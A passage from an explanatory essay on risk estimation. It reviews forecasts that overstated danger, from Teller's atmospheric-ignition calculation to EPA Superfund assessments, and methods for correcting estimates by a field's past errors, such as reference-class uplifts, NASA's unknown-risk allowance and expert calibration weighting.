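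| Electronics | Either | Depends on the product | Old data on parts; missing software and design faults |
| Chemical plants | Unknown | Teams often differ more than 1,000 times | Different methods and judgments |

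## Forecasts and analyses that overstated danger

Most of the understatements described so far came from people who judged something safe enough to build, launch or permit. Other people have judged something extremely dangerous and been just as wrong. They relied on a hurried first calculation, made bold public forecasts, misread the signs during an accident, or followed rules that require caution at every step.

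### A bomb that might ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, calculated that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a view from the time that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

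Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, checked the calculation and soon found that Teller had made unjustified assumptions. In 1946, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a report explaining why the fire would go out. The fire can keep burning only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. But hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is too transparent to trap the radiation.

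The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material, while the bombs dropped on Japan each fissioned about one kilogram.

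Teller's alarm took little more than some physicists' time, because they could check it on paper. The reassuring answer, in a 1946 report, was also a theoretical argument that could have been unsound, and the report called further work "highly desirable". Eight years later, the designers of Castle Bravo left out a reaction that mattered. Unlike their analysis, the 1946 report had some protection against such an error, because it used assumptions that made its conclusion harder to reach.

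### Snow's nuclear forecast and the Kuwait oil fires

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an American scientific meeting that, unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this "not a risk but a certainty", arguing on statistical grounds that if enough countries had enough bombs, accident, folly or madness would eventually set some off.

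No nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since 1945. Snow's main mistake was to treat something that might be very likely in the long run as certain within a decade. If the chance of an explosion is 2 percent a year, it is 87 percent over a century but only 18 percent over ten years. A 99 percent chance of an explosion within ten years requires a yearly chance of about 37 percent. Ten years without an explosion is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 37 percent but hardly any evidence against 2 percent.

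The forecast had a condition, which governments partly met in 1963 by signing a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The danger was also real. A few weeks after the speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. It is hard to identify any harm the forecast did, except perhaps making the next person to give such a warning less credible.

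A second public forecast failed within months. In early 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan and several atmospheric scientists had warned that smoke from such fires could rise high into the atmosphere, spread over Asia and damage harvests. They based the warning on research into nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight.

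The forecast depended on the smoke absorbing enough sunlight to heat up and keep rising. Researchers who flew through it that spring found that it contained less soot than expected and mostly stayed within a few kilometres of the ground, where rain soon removes smoke. Under the plume it was dark at midday and several degrees colder, but Asia's harvests were not damaged. Sagan later admitted the mistake. Other scientists had avoided it, including a team at the British Meteorological Office that expected serious effects only in the region. The failed forecast did not delay the firefighters, who put out the last well fire that November, but critics of nuclear winter have cited it ever since.

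### Mistakes made during reactor accidents

Officials have less time to check a warning during an accident. Two days after the Three Mile Island accident began in March 1979, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were worried about a large hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel. They calculated that radiation, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, might soon produce enough oxygen for the bubble to explode. The public heard about this on Saturday evening. By Sunday afternoon the staff had realised that oxygen could not accumulate, because with so much hydrogen in the water, radiation would also make the two gases recombine.

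The mistake terrified people living nearby for a night, but it was not the main reason some 140,000 people left the area during the accident. Many had already left on the Friday, after officials mistook a radiation reading taken directly above the plant for an off-site one. A presidential commission later concluded that the accident's main effect on health was mental stress.

But the same officials greatly underestimated the damage to the reactor core. Hydrogen had already burned in the building around the reactor on the first afternoon, and operators had dismissed the resulting jump in pressure as an electrical fault.

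In March 2011, after an explosion wrecked the building of reactor 4 at Fukushima, American officials came to believe that its pool of used fuel had no water left. The reactor held no fuel, so they inferred that the hydrogen behind the explosion came from overheated fuel in the pool. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that the pool was dry. The United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 km.

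Later inspections showed that water had covered the fuel throughout. The hydrogen had come from reactor 3 through shared ventilation pipes. The mistake probably led some Americans to leave places that were safe, although officials might have given similar advice anyway because three other reactors were melting. The fuel had also come close to being uncovered. Investigators for the US National Academies concluded that an unplanned leak of water into the pool from the space above the reactor had helped to keep it covered. Meanwhile, the plant's owner was understating the accident, and did not acknowledge until May that the three cores had melted.

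### Multiplying cautious assumptions

Unlike these officials, the people who estimate cancer risks for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have overstated them on purpose. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how the agency chose assumptions that gave high estimates at almost every step. Analysts often assumed that a factory ran at full capacity and that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot around it. They took cancer rates from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal and counted harmless tumours along with malignant ones. They also converted doses from animals to humans by surface area instead of weight, which multiplied the estimated risk by 13 when the animals were mice.

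Each choice may be sensible by itself, but the analysts multiply the results. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and analysts set each at twice its expected value, their estimate will be 32 times too high.

The problem remains if analysts choose each cautious value by a fixed statistical rule. Suppose each of the five factors follows a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is three times its median. Analysts who want only a 5 percent chance of understating the risk might use the 95th percentile of every factor, which gives an estimate 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 times the median risk. But all five factors are very unlikely to be that high at once, so the 95th percentile of the risk itself is only about 12 times the median.

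| Figure the analysts could report | Compared with the median risk | Chance that the true risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 50% |
| Mean | 3 times | 23% |
| 95th percentile of the risk | 12 times | 5% |
| Product of the five 95th percentiles | 243 times | 0.012% |

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, criticised how the EPA assessed risk in its Superfund programme, which cleans up abandoned toxic waste sites. The agency aimed to bring the cancer risk down to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, with no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people exposed facing a higher risk. Burmaster and Harris argued that its instructions made analysts multiply so many cautious values that the resulting clean-ups were far stricter than this goal. They objected that analysts who wanted a 1 in 20 chance of their estimate being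 too low ended up with a chance of about 1 in 8,500.

In *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997) compared risk estimates based on the EPA's cautious values with estimates based on average values at 141 Superfund sites. The cautious estimates were 27 times as high, the same increase that would result from multiplying three factors each set at three times its mean. With average values, the EPA could have chosen whether to clean up more than 40 percent of the sites where a clean-up was required.

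Overstating risks can lead to deaths as well as wasted money, because the size of the overstatement varies from one hazard to another. Suppose a waste site has a true risk of 1 in a million, which analysts overstate by a factor of 32, and a workplace chemical has a true risk of 10 in a million, which they overstate by a factor of 2. The waste site will look worse, at 32 in a million against 20. A regulator who can deal with only one of them will choose the waste site, and more people will die than if both estimates had been realistic.

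Finkel (1989), in *Has risk assessment become too conservative*, defended some of this caution, partly because a few very high values can pull up the mean of a skewed distribution. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, for example, only about a fifth had radon levels above the mean. Skew is a good reason to report the mean instead of the median, but it does not justify using the product of five 95th percentiles, which in the table is 80 times the mean. The mean would reach that product only if the 95th percentile of each factor were more than 200 times its median.

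Finkel's other points are stronger. Analysts also underestimated risk by omitting factors such as the chemicals people inhale while showering and the greater sensitivity of some people to carcinogens. For about two dozen substances with usable data on both animals and humans, one group found that estimates from the cautious methods of converting animal results agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancer rates seen in people. That comparison tested the estimates of each substance's potency, not the assumptions about exposure, so assuming that a person never goes indoors still exaggerates exposure.

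Some of the uncertainty is too great for either side to settle. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that estimates of the risk from one dry-cleaning solvent varied 35,000-fold, depending on which of two plausible values was used for each of three factors. They accept that nobody could tell which values were best. The evidence that Superfund estimates are too high therefore comes from how analysts calculate them, not from counts of cancer cases.

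### Lives saved by workplace safety rules

Deaths at work are much easier to count. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduces a safety rule, it estimates how many workers die each year from the hazard and what share of those deaths the rule would prevent. *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections* (Seong and Mendeloff, 2004) compared these estimates with later deaths for six rules issued between 1990 and 1996.

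| Rule | Deaths per year estimated by OSHA | Predicted fall | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical work | 235 | 41% | Deaths halved over about a decade, but mostly at times that did not fit the rule |
| Hazardous chemical processes | 330 | 40%, later 80% | Fire and explosion deaths halved in 1992, then stopped falling |
| Confined spaces | 63 | 85% | Deaths fell by up to 68%, with similar falls in states that already had such rules |
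| Electric power | 86 | 69% | No lasting fall until after 1997 |
| Logging | 158 | 70% | Almost no change |
| Scaffolds | 79 | 60% | Rate of fatal falls down 21% in four years |

OSHA appears to have overestimated how many lives each of the six rules saved, but it clearly overstated the original danger for only two, those on electrical work and chemical processes. For electrical work, Seong and Mendeloff put the true number of deaths at about 135 a year instead of 235, a difference that arose partly because the final rule left out power companies.

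All six overestimated what the rule would achieve. For electrical work, for example, OSHA counted only the 85 percent of injuries "not caused by human error" as preventable, although the rule mainly required training, which is meant to prevent human error. Overestimating a rule's effect means understating the danger that remains once it is in force. The forecasters at American mines made the same kind of error when they trusted liners and water treatment too much.

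OSHA's staff replied that their figures assumed every employer would obey the rules, and were not predictions. Seong and Mendeloff also left out rules that OSHA expected to save only a few lives, which made underestimates harder to find. They did little to control for other influences on the death rate, so their results are good evidence against a 70 percent fall in deaths but not against a fall of 10 or 20 percent.

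### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation say that governments often restrict things that turn out to be harmless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 alleged cases and judged only four to be real false alarms. Hansen and Tickner (2013) published the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

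A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

| Judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
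| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight (a crop disease), and swine flu. The harm was mostly economic, but the response to swine flu also killed people. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and as far as scientists knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine caused roughly one case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyse or kill, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

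Hansen and Tickner doubt that the 1976 decision to begin mass vaccination against flu was wrong given what officials knew. A flu pandemic in 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans. If the chance of a similar one in 1976 was 10 percent, the expected toll was 7,000 deaths, and mass vaccination was reasonable even though an epidemic was unlikely.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the reviewers had called risks "real" on weak grounds. For example, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a disputed statistical link as proof that a substance caused harm. By such standards, even a nonexistent risk could count as "real". The list gives this complaint some support, since it counts the food additive monosodium glutamate as a real risk.

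The reviewers also defined false alarms narrowly. They excluded the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although the claim was false and led many parents to refuse it. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but an estimate of how often warnings are wrong should include it. If all 11 cases without regulation were false, then adding the four official false alarms makes 15 of the 43 alarms in the "real", "never acted" and "false" groups false, or 35 percent. That is probably too high, because one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Leaving out the 11 gives 4 of 32, or 12.5 percent.

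Neither percentage includes the 32 unsettled cases, and some of those have since moved towards "false". For instance, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. The categories also don't account for size, so a hazard that kills ten people a year counts as real even if the original warning predicted 10,000 deaths. The percentages are good evidence that many supposed false alarms concerned real hazards, but they can't show whether the warnings overstated them.

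### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

A warning may also look false because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s some experts predicted that power grids, banks and air traffic control would fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

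People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great. The fault was certainly real. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that nobody had properly corrected miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. As a result, doctors told more than 150 of them that their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome was low when it was higher.

The best test of a warning is what happens to organisations that ignore it. Suppose experts predicted serious failures at 5 percent of organisations that made no repairs. If none of 100 such organisations had a serious failure, the prediction was probably wrong, because it implied a less than 1 percent chance of that result. Italy, Russia and many small businesses prepared much less for the Y2K bug than the American government and large American companies did, but they also had few serious problems. However, some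 of them relied less on old computers, and others used software that its makers had already repaired. They could also copy solutions from elsewhere when something failed. The comparison suggests that the worst predictions were greatly exaggerated, but it does not show that most of the spending was wasted.

The ozone layer is a clearer case of a warning that worked. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying it, and scientists could measure both the damage and the slow recovery. The early warnings were, if anything, too mild, since nobody had predicted the hole that researchers reported over Antarctica in 1985.

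Reassuring estimates can change the outcome too. Suppose analysts correctly estimate that the cold store will have one deadly release in 2,000 years. If the owner then installs another safeguard, the rate falls to one in 20,000 years and the estimate looks ten times too high. Suppose instead that they correctly estimate one in 20,000 years, and the owner decides that the valves need less testing. The rate rises, and the estimate looks too low. Accident records can therefore make alarming estimates look too high and reassuring ones too low, even if all were accurate when made.

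### Do alarms and reassurances err in opposite directions?

These cases show that people who estimate danger don't always understate it. They don't show how often people exaggerate danger, because most of these forecasts and analyses are famous for being wrong. Similarly, famous accidents don't show how often safety analyses underestimate risk.

One explanation fits many of the errors on both sides: people err towards the conclusion they are trying to support. OSHA's projections are the best evidence for this here. The agency overestimated what every rule would achieve and, in two cases, the number of deaths beforehand, and both errors made the rules look more worthwhile. If it had simply been inclined to see danger everywhere, it should have expected many deaths to continue under its new rules. Snow, who wanted an arms agreement, said disaster was certain without one. The managers who wanted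 to keep launching the Space Shuttle estimated a risk about a thousand times lower than their engineers did.

Motive does not explain every overstatement. Nobody at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island to explode, yet its staff overstated that danger while understating the damage to the core. Some exaggeration occurs because extreme estimates in either direction tend to be further from the typical outcome in similar cases than the truth is.

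If errors tend to favor the conclusion an analysis is meant to support, safety analyses will still mostly understate risk, because owners usually commission them to show that a system is safe enough. Superfund assessments are an important exception, because the rules for writing them favor caution. The 1960s estimate of 45,000 deaths from a reactor accident came from a similar focus on the worst case.

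False alarms are often easier to correct than false reassurances. Bethe found Teller's mistake quickly, the hydrogen scare lasted a weekend, and observations of the smoke over Kuwait disproved the climate forecast within months. An estimate of one accident in a million years can be badly wrong for decades before anyone finds out. But the EPA's cancer estimates are as hard to check as any reassurance, because one extra case among 100,000 people would be undetectable beside the roughly 40,000 who develop cancer anyway.

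## Correcting estimates by a field's past errors

If a field's past estimates have usually been too low, or too high, a regulator can multiply the next one by a correction factor calculated from those errors. The regulator doesn't need to know why the analysts went wrong, so a single factor can correct for the combined effect of missed hazards, selective scrutiny and incentives. But it helps only if the next analysis is wrong in roughly the same way as the earlier ones.

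### How to calculate a correction factor

Suppose a regulator of ammonia storage compares old predictions for five kinds of fault with the maintenance logs of several hundred tanks.

| Fault | Predicted per 1,000 tank-years | Recorded per 1,000 tank-years | Recorded divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Overfilled tank | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Leaking pipe | 10 | 50 | 5 |
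| Failed alarm | 5 | 60 | 12 |
| Power cut | 2 | 58 | 29 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 5, so the typical prediction was five times too low. One standard deviation of the ratios' logarithms corresponds to a factor of four, so about two thirds of future ratios should lie between 1.25 and 20.

A new analysis then claims that a tank will have one deadly release in a million years. The corrected median is 5 in a million. If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, the mean is higher:

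5 × exp((ln 4)²/2) ≈ 13 in a million.

The regulator should use the figure of 13 to calculate expected deaths. There is still a 12 percent chance that the true rate is below the original estimate, because some past predictions were too high.

Five cases are too few for a reliable factor. The 95 percent confidence interval for the typical ratio runs from 0.9 to 28, so the regulator can't be sure that predictions tend to be low. Thirty cases with the same scatter would narrow the interval to between 3 and 8. The regulator is also assuming that analysts misjudge deadly releases by as much as they misjudge stuck valves.

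Using the deadly releases themselves is harder. Most tanks never have one, so their ratio is zero, and a geometric mean can't include zeros. The regulator can only compare totals. If the estimates for 200 tanks imply half a release in total and two occur, the ratio is 4. Because this is a ratio of totals, it corresponds to the 13 in the example, not the 5, and it doesn't measure the spread. With only two releases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14.

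### Widening the range around an estimate

Another kind of correction keeps the central estimate but widens the range around it. The idea comes from the history of physics, where later measurements show how accurate earlier error bars were. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff plotted measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) points out that the measured values shifted by far more than their error bars, and that a dip in the values in the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing.

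Henrion and Fischhoff also counted how often a new result for a physical constant fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one. This should happen 2 percent of the time, but it happened about 10 to 40 percent of the time, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter's *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999).

*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) gives a procedure for measuring a field's past errors. The analyst collects old estimates that came with a stated error, finds a much more accurate modern value for each, and divides the difference between the two values by the stated error. For example, the electron mass recommended in 1961 differed from the value accepted in 1990 by 3.3 times its stated standard error. Across three sets of physical measurements, the difference exceeded two stated standard errors 15 to 30 percent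 of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent.

Shlyakhter assumed that the true standard deviation is at least as large as the stated one, and used a parameter, u, to describe how much larger it tends to be. If u is zero, the stated ranges are right. For values of u from 1 upwards, the chance that an error exceeds x stated standard deviations is roughly

exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)),

provided x is at least 3. The last column of the table applies this to a risk estimate whose authors are 95 percent sure that they are within a factor of ten.

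| Past record | u | Standard deviations needed for a 95% range | "Within a factor of 10" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate ranges | 0 | 1.96 | Within a factor of 10 |
| Physical and environmental measurements | About 1 | 3.8 | Within a factor of about 90 |
| Population and energy forecasts | About 3 | 8.1 | Within a factor of about 14,000 |

This method leaves the median unchanged, so it corrects overconfidence but not one-sided error. If u is 1, large errors are so common that the mean becomes infinite once the stated range is wider than a factor of about seven, unless the analyst sets an upper limit on the risk.

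Shlyakhter applied the method to the cancer risk for children who swallow soil containing benzene. With a u of 1, the 95th percentile of the risk was about 9 in a billion, roughly six times the uncorrected figure. Multiplying cautious values for each factor, as the EPA's analysts did at Superfund sites, gave almost the same result. Shlyakhter calls this a coincidence and warns that in other cases even a product of cautious values may not be cautious enough.

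A much larger set of data supports some of these figures. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and calculated how many standard errors would cover 95 percent of the differences between pairs of results. It took 3.5 in medicine, 3.7 in particle physics and 4.0 in nuclear physics, all close to Shlyakhter's 3.8. But it took 9.0 in studies where many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or one another's results, and 5.7 even when national laboratories compared their most important standards.

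Physicists usually know what earlier teams found, and may look harder for mistakes when their own result disagrees. If so, the physics record makes error bars seem more reliable than they are. The laboratories may instead have had harder measurements to make, but a widening factor taken from particle physics could easily be too small for a regulator's purposes.

### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

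Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the true risk for the Space Shuttle and for reactors was about 4 to 10 times the calculated risk. They used these and other records to write guidelines for new spacecraft, in which the analyst calculates the known risk and then adds a multiple of it for unknown or underappreciated hazards. The multiple depends on the technology and on how the organisation is run.

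| Circumstances | Multiple to add | Total risk compared with calculated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 time | Several rockets late in their history |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | 1 | 2 times | Delta rocket |
| New technology and time pressure, but safety ahead of cost | 2 | 3 times | Shuttle, if NASA had made its later improvements from the start |
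| New technology and time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | 4 | 5 times | Shuttle as flown |
| Extreme time pressure and technology well beyond past experience | Up to 9 | Up to 10 times | Early Soyuz rockets |

For a new spacecraft in the fourth row, if NASA will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew, the calculated risk must be no higher than 1 in 500. The allowance for unknown hazards shrinks with experience, because engineers fix each hidden fault once it appears. For the vehicles Benjamin and colleagues studied, total risk halved about every 40 flights while unknown hazards made up most of it.

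The evidence behind the table is weaker than its regular steps suggest. Most of the older rockets never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so there was no predicted risk to compare with the outcome. Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known and unknown risks from how each rocket's failure rate fell over time. They also found that Delta's early risk was about equal to its known risk, which implies an allowance of 0, yet they cite Delta in support of an allowance of 1. They describe the figures as indications of size, not rules, and say the figures do not apply if the original assessment knowingly left out important hazards.

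### Uplifts for the cost of public projects

The largest collections of predictions checked against outcomes concern money. British government departments add a percentage, called an optimism-bias uplift, to the estimated cost of a project before deciding whether to build it. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* took its uplifts from a 2002 study by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald. They range from 2 to 24 percent for the construction cost of standard buildings and from 6 to 66 percent for unusual civil engineering projects. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still covers the adjustment.

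Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed a version that uses the whole spread of past overruns. In reference-class forecasting, a planner finds a group of similar completed projects, lists how far each went over budget, and adds an uplift to the new estimate based on the acceptable risk of an overrun. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004) gives rail projects an uplift of 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. A railway estimated at £100 million would therefore have a budget of £140 million or £157 million.

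In 2020 the consultancy Oxford Global Projects recalculated the figures for the Department for Transport from far more projects.

| Type of project | Projects in 2004 | Projects in 2020 | Uplift for an even chance, 2004 and 2020 | Uplift for an 80% chance, 2004 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40%, 19% | 57%, 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15%, 16% | 32%, 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23%, 20% | 55%, 62% |

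Planners had used the old rail uplifts for 16 years when a larger reference class cut the typical figure by half. The choice of class still matters. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) found a typical overrun of 12 percent on 18 British rail projects, compared with 19 percent worldwide. But the British projects needed a higher uplift than the worldwide group, 68 percent, for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. With only 18 British projects, either difference could be due to chance.

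A field's median error can be much smaller than its mean error. In a set of 5,303 information technology projects, the median project came in exactly on budget, but the mean overrun was 42 percent. Oxford Global Projects calculated that mean after excluding the top and bottom 5 percent of results. This may be reasonable for planning an ordinary budget, but doing the same with reactors would exclude Chernobyl and Fukushima.

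### Weighting experts by tested calibration

Analysts often have no past predictions for the quantity they care about, only experts' estimates. Roger Cooke's "Classical Method" first tests the experts by asking them to give ranges for "seed" questions whose answers only the organisers know. When the organisers combine everyone's answers to the real question, they give more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions.

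Suppose two engineers each give 90 percent ranges for ten seed questions. One engineer's ranges contain the answer 8 times, and the other's only 4 times. If an engineer's ranges were 90 percent reliable, 8 or fewer would contain the answer about a quarter of the time, but 4 or fewer would do so only once in 7,000 tries. Cooke's method would therefore give the second engineer almost no weight, regardless of reputation. It also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can include the answer by giving a wide enough range.

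The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that the test mainly measures skill at expressing uncertainty, so a person who knows little about the subject could outscore an overconfident specialist. According to Rae and Alexander, Cooke replies that the weights are meant to capture calibration, and that someone well calibrated on the seed questions should be well calibrated on the real one. This seems plausible when the two kinds of question are alike, but for very rare accidents they can't be, because the organisers know the answers only for things that happen fairly often. An engineer may judge pump failures well and still be unable to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

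Weighting also can't correct an error that all the experts share. If every expert's estimate is at least five times too low, every weighted average of them will be too. Rae and Alexander accept that combining several people's judgments can help, but found no evidence that complicated ways of processing them work better than simple ones. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that simple averages often do nearly as well as more sophisticated combinations.

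### Evidence that corrected estimates are better

The most direct evidence comes from construction. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that supplies data for reference-class forecasts, cites research on 420 building projects in Turkey in which such forecasts predicted costs more accurately than conventional methods, especially early in a project. It also cites two small studies of British offshore wind farms, covering nine and ten farms, in which the method raised the chance of finishing on time and on budget. These studies are weaker evidence, because any larger budget is easier to keep to. The consultancy says the method outperforms others only if the projects are large and the reference class is similar and big enough, and it suggests using at least 20 to 30 past cases.

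Hammitt and Shlyakhter tested the widened ranges against 382 official forecasts of American energy use in 1990. They divided each error by the forecast's stated standard deviation and squared the result. The average would have been 1 if the stated ranges had been right, but it was 668. Widening the ranges with a u of 3 raised the expected average to 14.6, still far too low.

Nearly all of the gap came from 67 "blunders", Hammitt and Shlyakhter's term for forecasts that missed by more than ten stated standard deviations. The widened distribution implies about 10 such misses. Without the blunders, the actual average was 14.9 and the widened ranges implied 10.4, so the correction worked fairly well for ordinary errors. But the test was generous because Shlyakhter had chosen u by looking at the same forecasts. A fair test would calculate the correction from half of the forecasts and apply it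 to the other half.

No such test exists for catastrophes. The records of the Shuttle and of nuclear reactors can't confirm NASA's allowance, because Benjamin and colleagues used them to set it. Independent evidence would have to come from new spacecraft that had a full assessment before their first flight, and a few successful flights would provide little of it.

Some forecasters don't need a correction. When meteorologists give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute this to meteorologists making many similar forecasts and quickly learning the results. Correction factors are also calculated from past forecasts and their results, so they are easiest to calculate in fields where feedback may already have removed the error.

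### How corrections go wrong

When a field has no record of past errors, a regulator might correct its estimates with a factor from another field. A factor calculated from the American mines would raise a new estimate, while one from the long earthquake records would lower it, so an analyst who can choose the field after seeing the estimate can justify almost any result.

Double counting is a more ordinary mistake. Oxford Global Projects removed any contingency, the reserve for unexpected costs, from the original budgets before calculating overruns, so the uplift is meant for a budget without one. Adding 57 percent to a rail budget that already includes a 20 percent reserve brings the total to 88 percent above the budget without the reserve. In risk assessment, cautious assumptions can hide a much larger reserve. The EPA's assumptions made Superfund estimates 27 times as high as average values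 did, and multiplying those estimates by five would make them 135 times as high.

People also adjust their estimates when they know a correction is coming. Suppose the limit for a plant is 1 in 100,000 per year and the regulator multiplies every estimate by five. An analyst who honestly expects 1 in 100,000 knows the plant will exceed the limit after the correction, but it will just pass if the analyst can find reasons to report 1 in 500,000. If most analysts do this and the true risk is still five times their honest view, the regulator's next set of records will show a true risk 25 times the reported one. Raising the factor to 25 would then penalize the analysts who never lowered their figures. A separate factor for each firm would be fairer, but few firms have enough predictions that have been checked against outcomes to calculate one.

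Analysts can understate risk without being dishonest. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, observe that analysts put less effort into a model once its answer seems good enough to make the case. Dezfuli was one of the three people who proposed NASA's allowance. Requiring a margin lowers the risk estimate that counts as good enough, but analysts can still stop when they reach it.

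Project sponsors can also argue for a smaller correction. The British government's plans for HS2, a high-speed railway, began with the highest recommended uplift and then reduced it for each risk that managers planned to deal with. According to an article published by LSE, this reintroduced optimism into the estimate. The managers of past projects also had plans for dealing with risks, and those projects still went over budget. A planner who wants a lower uplift should have to show that earlier projects with the same safeguards had smaller overruns.

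### When to add a term for argument failure

Multiplying an estimate to correct it assumes that the number contains some information about the risk. If the argument behind the estimate has failed outright, the number may contain none. For example, reports on two similar plants might claim accident rates of one in a million and one in a trillion, with both overlooking the same hazard. The true rates could be nearly identical, but multiplying both estimates by the same factor would leave them a million times apart.

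An added term deals with this better. If p is the claimed risk, m the correction factor, f the chance of argument failure and r the risk if the argument fails, then

corrected risk = (1 − f) × m × p + f × r.

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with a correction factor applied to the term for the case where the argument is sound. The table uses the mean factor of 13 from the ammonia example. It assumes a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is unsound, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 if it is.

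| Claimed risk | Multiplied by 13 | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 130 in a million | 130 in a million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.3 in a million | 2.3 in a million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.013 in a million | 1.01 in a million |

The added term makes no visible difference to the largest claimed risk, so the regulator should put any effort there into improving the multiplier. The multiplier hardly matters for the smallest claimed risk, so the regulator should ask how likely the argument is to be wrong and what would follow if it were.

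Past predictions can help with both questions. The 67 blunders among the 382 energy forecasts suggest that f was about 18 percent in that field, although some of the blunders may have been small errors in forecasts with very narrow ranges. For r, the analyst can use the record of similar systems. Benjamin and colleagues count 21 failures in the first five launches of each of 15 rocket families, or 28 percent of launches. If an assessment gives a new rocket a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on an early flight, and there is a 10 percent chance that the assessment is unsound, the corrected risk is about 1 in 35. Multiplying the original estimate by NASA's largest factor would give only 1 in 100.

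The choice also depends on how engineers reduce the risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend a multiplier by arguing that good repairs remove unknown hazards along with known ones. After the Columbia disaster, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a narrow repair does not have this benefit. In the earlier cold store example, where unlisted hazards caused half the risk, a doubled estimate would have been right at first but more than five times too low once the owner had made only the listed accidents rarer. Adding a fixed amount for the unlisted hazards would have been right both times.

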